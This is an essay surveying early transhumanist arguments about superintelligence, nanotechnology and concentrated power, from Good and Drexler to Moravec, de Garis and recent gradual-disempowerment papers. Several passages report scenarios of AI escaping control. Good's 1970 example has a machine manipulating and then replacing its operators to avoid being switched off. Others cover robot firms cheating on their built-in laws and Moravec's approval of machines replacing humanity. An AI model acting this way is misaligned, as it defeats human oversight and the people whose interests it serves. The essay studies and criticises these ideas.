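# Early transhumanist debates on whether superintelligence would empower or endanger people

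## The writers, where they argued and what they disagreed about

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Between the mid-1980s and 2008, a small number of transhumanists and a few scientists and novelists from outside the movement argued about what would happen once somebody built a mind much cleverer than any human one. Some expected long lives and more freedom, others expected tyranny, mass murder or human extinction, and a few held both views at different times.

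Most of these writers made their living from other work. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His 1993 essay made "the singularity" the group's word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. K. Eric Drexler was an engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced molecular manufacturing to the public. Hugo de Garis worked on artificial brains. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and came from well outside the movement when he entered the argument in 2000. Robin Hanson did AI research before he became an economist.

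Max More, originally Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate in philosophy. He took the new name as a commitment to constant self-improvement, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). James Hughes was a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and his history of the movement is useful but partisan. Two Swedes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, joined the debates in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest, had no degree and from 2000 worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he helped found.

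None of these writers had a superintelligence, or anything near one, to examine. They argued from evolution, economics, military history and the growth of computing power, so their disagreements often stemmed from their different assumptions.

### Where they met

The oldest meeting place was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Two years later More and a fellow graduate student, T. O. Morrow, started *Extropy* magazine, named for the opposite of entropy. The articles in More's *Extropy collection* discuss copying minds into computers, wormholes, and how society might hold together after a singularity. The Extropians, as this circle called itself, opened an email list in 1991, and More and Morrow set up the Extropy Institute in 1992. Moravec argued in the keynote at its first conference, in 1994, that robots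 would inevitably supersede humans. The Observer (1995) described the group's T-shirts, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and special handshake.

The Extropians' mailing list mattered more than meeting in person. Hughes reports that it attracted thousands of subscribers in its first decade, and that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. In a poll of early 2002, more than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017. Hughes also complains that subscribers generally dismissed catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth accepting. But he was by then secretary of a sister organisation with different politics, and the archived threads contain a good deal of worried argument.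 The archive goes back only to 1996, which *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, attributes to an agreement among subscribers to keep their discussions private.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the sister organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in early 1998 (Hughes dates it to 1997). They wanted it to be academically respectable and open to people of all political views. More and other leading Extropians helped to write its founding documents, so the two camps always overlapped. From about 2001 Yudkowsky ran another email list, SL4, for people who already took the singularity seriously and wanted to argue about how to bring it about safely. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how much futurism a person can take calmly.

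### The concepts

In *FAQ*, a message to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He included general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills, so a machine that could only prove theorems would not qualify. He left open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it has experiences.

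In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described how superintelligence might arise. He argued that a machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was still hopeful, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

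Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. If the first redesign takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never reaches two months, however many redesigns there are. If each later one instead takes twice as long, because the easy improvements have already been made, the first seven take more than ten years. A rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence is called a hard takeoff if it happens within hours to months, and a soft takeoff if it takes years to decades.

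Intelligence amplification, or IA, means making existing people smarter with tools, implants or changes to their biology, instead of building a separate AI. It is appealing because an amplified person starts out with human motives, but this is also a problem because those motives include ambition and revenge.

An upload is a human mind copied into a computer and run there. Bostrom (1998) explained to the list that somebody would scan the synaptic structure of a brain and then carry out the same computations electronically. By one estimate in More's collection, this would require about 10¹⁸ bits of memory and 10¹⁶ operations per second. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would do more than two years' thinking in a day. It could also copy itself, so one uploaded person might amount to a workforce or an army.

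Molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom. Its central device, the assembler, is a hypothetical machine too small to see, with computer-controlled arms that put each molecule in place, much as ribosomes in living cells string amino acids into proteins. An assembler could build copies of itself, and thirty doublings would turn one into about a billion, so the same writers expected very cheap goods and very cheap weapons. In 2003, people who followed the field commonly guessed that the first assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade, but nobody has built one.

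### Optimism as a rule for action

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) called the third of the Extropians' five principles Dynamic Optimism. He meant an optimism based on action, and he declared it incompatible with passive faith, meaning confidence that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems for us. Outsiders could still easily assume that the Extropians thought everything would turn out fine, and the principle's name made that more likely.

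More distinguished optimism from the expectation that life will get better in an essay he wrote in 1990 and later revised. Fabulich (1997), in *Re: Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?*, reposted it for a subscriber who feared she could no longer keep up with the pace of change. More writes that the expectation is a factual belief, which is either right or wrong. Optimism goes further and consists of "personal commitments to certain modes of thinking and behaving". He lists twelve characteristics of the dynamic optimist, including questioning supposed limits, refraining from complaint, taking calculated risks and accepting responsibility for results. More considers a person who believes that all will be well but does nothing about it a foolish optimist.

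A person can therefore accept the rule without the forecast, or the forecast without the rule. A dynamic optimist might put the chance of a good outcome from nanotechnology at 20 per cent and work every day to raise it to 25. Someone else might put it at 90 per cent and do nothing to help bring it about.

More himself did not keep the two entirely separate. He thought that a realist must normally be an optimist, and in the *Principles* he predicted "potent antidotes to many ancient human ailments", provided that people take charge. His evidence was also narrower than he needed. He relied on a study by the psychologist Martin Seligman of newly hired insurance salespeople at Met Life, in which the optimists outsold the pessimists by 8 per cent in the first year and 31 per cent in the second. That supports the claim that hopeful people persist and that persistence sells insurance, but it applies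 to dangerous technology only where effort decides the outcome. People can work harder on a defence, but their optimism will not help if an attacker strikes before the defence is ready.

The name gave trouble too. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, proposed "Practical Optimism" instead, to suggest something critical and not mindless. Two years later a subscriber recalled, in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, that many people had found the old term Pollyannish. It reminded this writer of the sales types at former employers, forever racing towards the next great fix without checking whether it worked: "Very dynamic, very optimistic, and very useless." (Salespeople, as it happens, were More's best evidence.)

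The philosopher Danaher lists four premises that anyone defending optimism about technology as a claim about the world must defend: one about the facts, one about values, one about how the facts measure up to the values, and one about what technology contributes. More's rule needs none of these premises, which makes it hard to refute but also no help in deciding what to fear.

### Four dangers and three questions

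The writers often did not distinguish between four dangers, including misuse and power concentration. Misuse is harm by people who deliberately use a technology to destroy or oppress. Bostrom's web introduction to the movement, reprinted in *What is transhumanism* (2013), gives the standard example of a terrorist group that obtains nanotechnology before anybody has built adequate defences. Power concentration means that one person, firm, state or machine gains lasting control over everyone else, which can happen without violence.

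Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals that no human chose or can correct. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1970 passage in which Good was already worrying about this. Some people proposed standing ready to switch off the power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, keep them well paid and unworried about their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

An accident can happen without a malicious person or a machine with goals, for example if a self-copying device escapes from a poorly sealed laboratory. The World Transhumanist Association's founding declaration, which Hughes reprints, mentions extinction through "some disaster or war", which at least separates accidents from deliberate harm.

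An argument Cade made in 1966, also in the timeline, shows how easily the other dangers blur together. Cade argued that a nation led by a superhuman machine would come to dominate the world, so some nation would eventually build one. But a nation that gave its machine all the information it needed would have surrendered control to it. The argument begins with one country ruling the others and ends with a machine ruling them all, and precautions against the first may do nothing to prevent the second. Giving a technology to everybody guards against monopoly but also arms murderers, while giving it only to one careful government keeps it from murderers but creates a monopoly. Neither policy is much use if the machine has goals of its own.

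A hypothetical subscriber to the Extropians list in 1999, who looks after a bank's computer network, shows how one person could be optimistic about nanotechnology and afraid of superintelligence. For ten years she has watched attackers find security holes and her colleagues close them. She expects the same with nanotechnology, so its misuse worries her little. But she also knows that programs often do what she typed and not what she meant, and she fears a superintelligent program that does this and resists correction.

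Most of the disagreements are about three questions: who gets the technology first and by how much, whether defence keeps up with attack, and what goals the superintelligence would have. How concentrated power becomes depends heavily on the size of the lead. After a hard takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive, while a soft takeoff gives rivals years to copy or steal the technology, or to catch up.

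Bostrom was not sure that an adequate defence against nanotechnology was possible, and he allows in *What is transhumanism* that attack might have "a decisive intrinsic advantage". Spreading the technology widely is suicidal if attack has that advantage, but otherwise it may be the best protection against a tyrant.

Good wrote in 1959 that an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Some later writers thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at good aims on its own. Others did not think human survival was the right test of a good outcome.

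## Drexler's 1986 warning about states with nanotechnology and AI

Most of *Engines of Creation* is hopeful. Drexler describes assemblers growing a rocket engine in a vat of fluid in less than a day, with almost no human supervision, and he expected the same method to make most other goods very cheaply. He also proposed cell repair machines, no bigger than bacteria, that would enter cells and mend damaged molecules. He thought they would cure most diseases and greatly lengthen life. His warning about governments follows from the same premise, because automated production could also make weapons without workers.

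### States that no longer need people

In the chapter "Engines of Destruction", Drexler begins by arguing that states depend on their people's work. Most adults work, most children are growing up to work, and what they produce pays for the government and its army. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects therefore has a reason to keep them alive. Drexler adds that mass murder has been troublesome to organise, though totalitarian governments still killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century.

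Drexler warned that self-copying assemblers would replace the people who make, move and grow things. AI would replace engineers, scientists, administrators and perhaps leaders, and the two technologies together would produce robots able to do the remaining work, including fighting. A tyrant could use these technologies to watch and drug his subjects more thoroughly than any before him, but he would have little reason to control people because he could discard them instead.

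Drexler thinks the outcome depends on whether a state exists to serve its people or treats them as its servants. A democracy that no longer needs clerks and taxpayers can let them do something else, but a state that evolved to exploit people no longer has a reason to keep them. Two chapters later, he answers writers who thought that complex technology must lead to totalitarian government. If they were right, he says, states "needing neither workers nor soldiers might well discard most of the population." He argues that they were wrong because liberty had survived comparable challenges. Representative government evolved when states outgrew direct democracy, and the rule of law evolved when state power threatened to crush freedom.

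Drexler makes a good case that people would lose the protection of being needed by their rulers, but a weaker case that slaughter would follow. Losing a reason to keep people alive does not give rulers a reason to kill them. The abundance Drexler predicted would also make it very cheap to feed everybody, so even an indifferent ruler could afford to. Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments can live on revenue that a small workforce produces. Norway and Kuwait spend much of that revenue on their citizens, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea have left most people poor. None of these governments has discarded its population, but all of them still need soldiers and police.

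### Why he would not stop the research

Drexler considered several ways of stopping the research and rejected them all. He argued that if individual scientists held back, others would carry on, and that campaigners could win a ban only where the people hold power, which would let a more repressive state take the lead. He thought such a ban would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy it, so its people can still resist an invader, whereas an aggressor with assemblers and AI could rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis".

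A verifiable worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he saw two obstacles. First, negotiators would have no natural place to draw a line. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which sets them apart from other activities, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small and profitable steps. Second, inspectors would have to find microscopic replicators and intangible software, perhaps in a single hacker's basement. This second obstacle has so far been smaller for AI than he expected because developers train the leading systems in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, though a finished system is much easier to copy and conceal.

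Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries armed with nuclear weapons. Drexler also asked whether anyone could trust the conqueror to suppress its own research and to monitor the whole world forever.

Drexler was nearly as doubtful about racing ahead in secret. He thought the Soviet leadership would find out, fear a decisive weapon and perhaps attack while it still could. A balance of power would not last, since "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Sharing the technology with the Soviet Union might keep the two sides level, but he compared that to two gunmen with weapons drawn, where whoever shoots first wins. He thought opponents of the technology could still help by delaying particular dangerous developments until defences were ready.

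### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler proposed that the democracies stay far enough ahead that they would not panic. They would do the first dangerous work in sealed laboratories, tiny containers that pass information in and out but destroy their contents if anybody breaks in. Outside the laboratories, people would use limited assemblers that could not copy themselves freely. Keeping the first designs secret would give the democracies more time, which they would use to build active shields.

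An active shield is an automated or semi-automated system that protects people without threatening anybody. Drexler's clearest example is a set of satellites that fire only when they detect a massive flight of missiles. They would be useless for a blockade or for shooting down a rival's defences, and their builders could make them unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. Generals would not command them day to day. Drexler imagined something closer to an immune system for dangerous replicators, with microscopic machines patrolling the environment and destroying intruders.

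Drexler gave two arguments that defence would win. Established defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies, as the body does against a germ. They would also have better designs. If automated engineering systems work a million times faster than human engineers, a leader who runs them for one year gets a million years' worth of engineering. He hoped this would be enough to build a shield against every physically possible threat.

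Both arguments assume that the attackers are weak. Drexler was not confident about an open-ended race between powers that both had assemblers, and he expected the leader to prevent one by using its temporary advantage to stop opponents from catching up. Shields would then only have to defend against what someone could gather in secret inside the protected territory. But in the next chapter he told the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. These aims seem hard to reconcile, because a rival government forbidden to build assemblers on its own soil would lose some control over it and would probably recognize the loss.

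The plan also relies heavily on the automated engineers being trustworthy. In these chapters, Drexler responds to the risk of losing control by arguing that AI systems can control other AI systems, much as institutions control other institutions. The analogy works only if the controlling systems are themselves reliable.

### Does a trustworthy leader have to stay trustworthy?

Drexler knew that he was proposing "a concentration of power greater than any in history." He relied on institutions to limit it, with checks and balances, free speech, courts, and purposes and methods open to the public. He wanted the institutions' objectives to be very hard to change, so that even opponents might trust them. He pointed out that democratic governments can already blast continents and imprison or kill their citizens, and that people can live with this because those governments are fairly tame. He thought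 democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil.

Drexler proposed the fact forum to guard against incompetence. It was a public procedure modelled on courts and scientific journals. Each side in a technical dispute would list its key facts, a referee would look for statements that both accepted, and a panel chosen with both sides' consent would write up what remained uncertain. The forum would not recommend policy. One question he had in mind for it was whether people could trust a particular AI system.

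Drexler's evidence that governments can be restrained comes from governments that still needed people. A president who orders an illegal massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and if a parliament ignores taxpayers, they may stop paying. By Drexler's argument, a state with nanotechnology and AI would no longer need those soldiers or taxpayers. The courts and the free press would remain, but they would have to restrain a government that no longer depended on anyone's cooperation.

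Active shields partly solve this problem because nobody commands them, so nobody can misuse them. But the leader still has to be trustworthy while it designs and builds the shields, and for longer if they ever need changing. Suppose engineers find a fault in a shield after twenty years. If they can reprogram it, a later government can order them to add its political enemies to the list of intruders. A shield that cannot be changed would preserve its builders' good intentions, but everybody would have to live with the fault.

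In 2004 Nanotechnology Now published a proposal by a writer who called active shields "seemingly suicidal" but admitted that he had long been unable to think of an alternative. He described the one he now offered as insane in its own way.

Drexler became more guarded about war. In *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), he, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit give a clear yes to the question of whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world could keep the peace. The next chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe and the United States race to catch up, and military planners play through nanotechnology wars and come away shaken.

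### Gubrud's arms race

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland thought such a race was the most likely outcome. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he doubted that any country would get the decisive lead that Drexler's plan needed. Research was already under way across the industrial world, and the cost of developing the technology would rise steeply the sooner a country tried to get it, so even an enormous national programme might gain a lead of only a few years. The leading country would then have to decide whether to use that lead to impose a world order, at the risk of nuclear war, and Gubrud doubted that elected politicians would dare.

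Drexler expected that if several rival countries had assemblers, both arms races and crises would be unstable, because a country could gain a real advantage by surging ahead in an arms race or striking first in a crisis.

Gubrud bases his case for the first kind on how fast assemblers could multiply. If an assembler can copy itself in fifteen minutes, a country that starts fifteen minutes after its rival has half as many machines, and one that starts an hour late has a sixteenth as many. He thought that mature systems might turn all the available matter and energy into weapons in about a day. A government that suspects its neighbour of starting therefore cannot wait for confirmation, and one that knows its technology is inferior may start early and in secret.

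For the second kind, he looked at the oceans and space, where no border separates the forces. Both sides would fill the sea with small combat machines until each machine had enemies close by. The closer they are, the less time a victim has to respond, and an order to counterattack cannot travel faster than light. As the build-up continues, an attacker gains more by striking everywhere at once.

Gubrud argued that AI alone might lead to much the same dilemmas. People had limited the pace of the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Advanced artificial general intelligence, a term he was among the first to use, would allow a fully automated war machine that obeys without delay or resistance. He also feared that undemocratic states might respond to "surplus" populations with mass deportation or genocide, a fear close to Drexler's point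 about discarded people. His worst case for the arms race was that assemblers and advanced AI would arrive together, or that AI would come first, as it has so far, and speed up the design of weapons.

Gubrud and Drexler therefore agreed that a balance between armed rivals would not hold. They disagreed about whether one side could gain a decisive lead first. Gubrud thought it could not, and wanted a single international security system with strict arms control. He had a partial answer to the problem of the hacker in the basement. A secret laboratory may be impossible to find, but a country can let its treaty partners check that it is not mass-producing weapons or preparing the facilities to do so. His own figures weaken this answer, because inspectors who detected a one-day build-up on its first morning would have only hours to act. He conceded that such a system would collapse if nations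 kept threatening one another.

Drexler has since moved closer to this approach. His *About the Author* page describes recent work on AI, cooperative security and "structured transparency", which broadly means letting others verify particular facts without showing them everything.

### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

Drexler also warned that tough artificial bacteria might escape by accident, outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario, known as grey goo, became far more famous than his argument about states. Nobody made careful calculations about it until the spring of 2000, after Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research had brought the subject to a wide audience.

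In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) first worked out what would happen if nothing slowed the replicators down. He assumed a device of about 70 million atoms that copies itself every 100 seconds. Life on Earth contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such devices, and a single one could multiply to that mass in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The time needed to spread would not protect the biosphere, because devices drifting on the wind would cover the globe in about a month from one place, or in only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places.

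Heat slows the replicators much more. Freitas used Drexler's estimate for this kind of chemistry and assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 million joules. If the swarm grows too fast, it burns or boils the material it consumes. If it grows slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, close to the level he thought climatologists would notice immediately, it needs around 20 months to finish. A faster swarm is hotter and easier to detect. The result depends heavily on the energy assumption. A process that released a thousandth as much energy could complete the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling the water, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

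His most worrying case was grey dust, airborne replicators that take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight. They would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days, leaving defenders who waited for the first dimming about three and a half hours to respond. As a defence, he designed a fleet of robots carrying fine nets, with 88 kilograms of robots ready at each of a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, so a sweep begun at the first dimming would not finish before the sky went dark. By then, however, the dust would be shading itself and growing much more slowly, which would let the defenders catch up. Sensitive dust monitors might also detect it far earlier.

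Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined, but he calculated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic robots. Checking every cell in a human body once a day would take about 100 billion per person. He also estimated that 5 trillion hostile robots of the same size could kill a person in one second. By his formula, 100 billion would need about 40 minutes, so whoever could re-equip the monitoring robots as weapons could kill everyone they protect in under an hour. A defence on this scale against accidents and terrorists would create the concentrated power that Drexler's institutions were supposed to restrain.

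On the Extropians' list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but had several concerns about them. Another subscriber raised a more damaging objection in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, arguing that armies would use nanotechnology to build better jet fighters and then huge numbers of nuclear weapons long before anybody fought with swarms of replicators. Even if Freitas was right in every detail, there might still be no safe path to the technology.

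Drexler came to a similar view. By 2004 he no longer treated an accident with runaway replicators as a main concern, but he kept his warning about states. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not require free-living replicators, because a fixed factory that cannot move about or feed on natural materials would be simpler and more efficient. Somebody could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, they argued, but it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

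People still disagree about whether such factories can be built. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the physicist Richard Jones, the chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among Drexler's critics, and reports his reply that they misunderstand his work. However, the argument that states could discard people does not depend on the factories if AI and ordinary robots can replace enough workers and soldiers.

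### Losing influence without a tyrant

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from a premise much like Drexler's, that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part in them. AI weakens that need. The paper argues that people could gradually lose their influence over these systems, with no single breakthrough and no hostile machine, until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

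Drexler's catastrophe requires a government to decide to get rid of its people, but the later version needs no such decision. A firm replaces its accountants because its competitors have done so, a ministry lets software draft its rules, and a government that now taxes AI companies instead of wages listens more to those companies. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it. This matters most for democracies, which Drexler treated as the safer kind of state, because their institutions too could stop responding to people whose work and taxes they no longer need. Drexler's remedies do not help much. An active shield defends against an attacker, and this scenario has none, while a democracy that races to stay ahead may replace its own people sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call instead for more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society.

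*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a chain of events in which capable AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. On this account, much of the protection has to come after AI is in use, by managing how it enters the economy and making sure that people's needs are met. That would prevent starvation, but people who live on payments from a government they cannot influence are still disempowered.

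*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and in a related one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs can still strike and vote, and may do both to slow AI down. A gradual process would give them time to do so, which Drexler's tyrant would not. But they would have to act while employers still needed some of them, and the early losses may seem too small to fight over.

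## Moravec and de Garis on machines that replace humans

Drexler and Gubrud both wanted people to survive and stay in charge. Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, thought machines would take over regardless of what people wanted, and he counted this as a success. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988), reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he looks forward to a "postbiological" world that belongs to humanity's "own artificial progeny". Hugo de Garis made much the same forecast, but he expected people to fight a world war over whether to build such machines.

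### Children of the mind

Animals inherit nearly everything through their genes. People also inherit a culture, stored in brains, libraries and, increasingly, computers, which so far has needed living people to maintain it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will continue without human bodies and our DNA will be "out of a job". He did not see this as much of a loss. Having children passes on a reshuffled set of genes, but much of what a person has learned dies with them, and Moravec cared more about the learning. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would learn our skills and share our goals and values.

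In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the work of a human retina, and ten thousand times as many to do the work of a whole brain. Based on these figures, he expected robots with the brainpower of reptiles by 2010, of mammals by 2020, of primates by 2030 and of humans by 2040, if computing power kept growing a thousandfold every twenty years. The reptile-level robots would clean houses and cook particular gourmet meals, but no such robot was on sale in 2010. He was right, though, that reasoning is much easier for computers than handling objects, and in 2026 AI is still better at writing software than at tidying a kitchen.

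### A pension for the human race

Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people, including running a company. Robot firms would therefore outcompete human ones, and The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports his view that people would own the robot firms only in name.

Moravec saw that replacing workers with robots could wreck the economy. Robots do not buy luxuries and people without wages could not afford them, so in the extreme case firms would fill warehouses with unsold goods. The owners would still have money, but he doubted that everybody else would tolerate a small class of idle heirs when they could vote to change the system. He thought the easiest change in the United States would be to fund Social Security, the state pension, from taxes on robot firms and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. When Blair asked about poor countries in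 *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, Moravec pointed to Kuwait, where almost everybody was already rich without much work. He had come to favour redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes".

Moravec relied partly on customers to keep the firms paying the tax, since a company that failed to please its customers would go bankrupt. This gives each firm a reason to make good products, but it gives the firms as a group no reason to pay the tax. Suppose they pay $100 billion, the government hands it out as pensions, and people spend it all on the firms' products. The firms get their money back but have given away $100 billion worth of goods, so as a group they would be better off not paying.

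Moravec also relied on votes, which he called one of the few advantages humans would keep, since people would never let robots vote. But a vote to tax the firms has no effect unless somebody can collect, and he envisioned the government buying the force to do so from other robot companies. The pension therefore depends on what the designers build into the machines. He wanted them to include something like the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, so that the firms would have no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding firms act together against any outlaw, and other clauses would limit the dangerous powers that firms could sell to people. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, because a designer can make a robot that enjoys serving, much as evolution made worker ants.

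In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt asked whether such firms would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, as companies already do. Moravec answered by citing the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws inside them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did. His only method for doing it was "a period of tuning" while the firms found creative readings of the rules. That would work only if the mistakes were small enough for people to survive and correct.

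### Why the pension would not last

Some people would want to become robots themselves. Moravec thought that transformed humans with unlimited power might trample the planet, so he proposed that anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human limits should leave it. These people, whom he called Exes, would give up their vote, pension and police protection, and would get a severance payment large enough to set up home in space. Firms would also move dangerous research off the Earth to escape high taxes. Vinge summed up the scenario by saying that old-style humans get the Earth and "hardball competition rules elsewhere".

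A robot company on Earth might go bankrupt and leave its research division running unsupervised on an asteroid. Its inbuilt laws would matter less and less as it redesigned itself without human voters. It would have to keep improving, because its neighbours would dismantle anything that fell behind for its material. Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy, and his only protection for Earth was an extension of the police clauses. Earth's defenders would fall further behind every year, whereas Drexler's plan for defence depended on the defenders staying ahead.

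"I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, adding that the takeover would be swift and painless. He expected people's comfortable retirement to be only a stage before robots replaced them. He refused to call this humanity's demise, since he saw the robots as a continuation of us that could recreate everyone who had ever lived as a simulation.

### Cosmists and Terrans

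De Garis wrote his essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* in May 1989 and published it the following year (de Garis, 1990). "Artilect" is short for artificial intellect. His book *The Artilect War* came out in 2005, and in a short paper with the same title he calculates how far an artilect might surpass a person. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and switched each atom in a femtosecond could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. This compares processing rates, not intelligence, and de Garis knew that somebody would still have to learn from neuroscience how to turn processing power into intelligence. He also expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and no computer on sale comes close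 to that.

De Garis predicted that people would divide into camps over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists would be in favour, seeing human concerns as petty in a universe of a trillion trillion stars and treating the building of something greater as a kind of religion. The Terrans would be against, because an artilect might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and might hope to avoid the conflict that way. He thought they would make it worse, since Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and would encounter more and more Cyborgs in daily life.

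In de Garis's scenario, the war would begin before any machine had harmed anyone. As household robots grew cleverer each year, political parties would form around the question, and then people would start murdering the heads of AI companies and burning down robot factories. The Terrans could not wait for proof that artilects were dangerous, because by then they would be unable to fight the machines. They would reason that killing a few million Cosmists was better than losing billions of people, so they would seize power and start a purge. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves in advance. Gubrud describes governments in a very similar position, unable to wait for confirmation that a neighbour is building assemblers.

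De Garis got his estimate of billions of deaths by extending a graph. The Napoleonic Wars killed about a million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million. So between 1815 and 1945 the death toll of the largest war rose by a factor of 50 to 100, and another such rise by 2075 would give between 2.5 and 10 billion. The upper figure exceeds the world's present population. Three wars are also a weak basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

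His political predictions are also hard to reconcile. He argues that nobody will stop the Cosmists because China and the United States cannot let each other get ahead in robot soldiers. But in his scenario the Terrans strike by taking over a world government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century. A world government would have ended that rivalry, and it could ban artilects without a massacre. The Cosmists might still leave Earth. In the version that *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) described to the Extropians, they flee into space to build their machines, and the Terrans chase them.

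### Would people agree to it?

Finney noticed that the two forecasts were very similar. Both men expected machines to surpass people within the century and the most ambitious minds to end up in space, but Moravec expected a period of stability, while de Garis expected violence.

Moravec thought people would agree to be replaced by machines one purchase at a time. They would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious and had their interests at heart. When Platt asked about people who did not want this, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. But buying a cleaning robot does not mean agreeing that its descendants should inherit the Earth. Moravec also undercut his own talk of choice by saying that "progress is inflicted on people", just as natural evolution is.

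At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. The result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, and he concluded that the even split would make the war more bitter. But he also reports that most people were, like him, highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people are usually unwilling to take part in a purge. Audiences at talks about artilects are also an unusual sample. Still, the votes are evidence against Moravec's assumption that everyone will eventually agree.

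Moravec's plan could settle the conflict between the camps, since the Cosmists and Cyborgs would leave while the Terrans kept the Earth and received a pension. But in his *Wired* interview, Moravec describes the machines coming back, so Terrans who had read it would be foolish to accept the plan.

### Likely is not the same as acceptable

Moravec often conflated the claim that machines will replace people with the claim that this would be all right. Vinge, who liked this kind of argument, warned in 1998 that many successful ideologies had paired a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not the claims were true.

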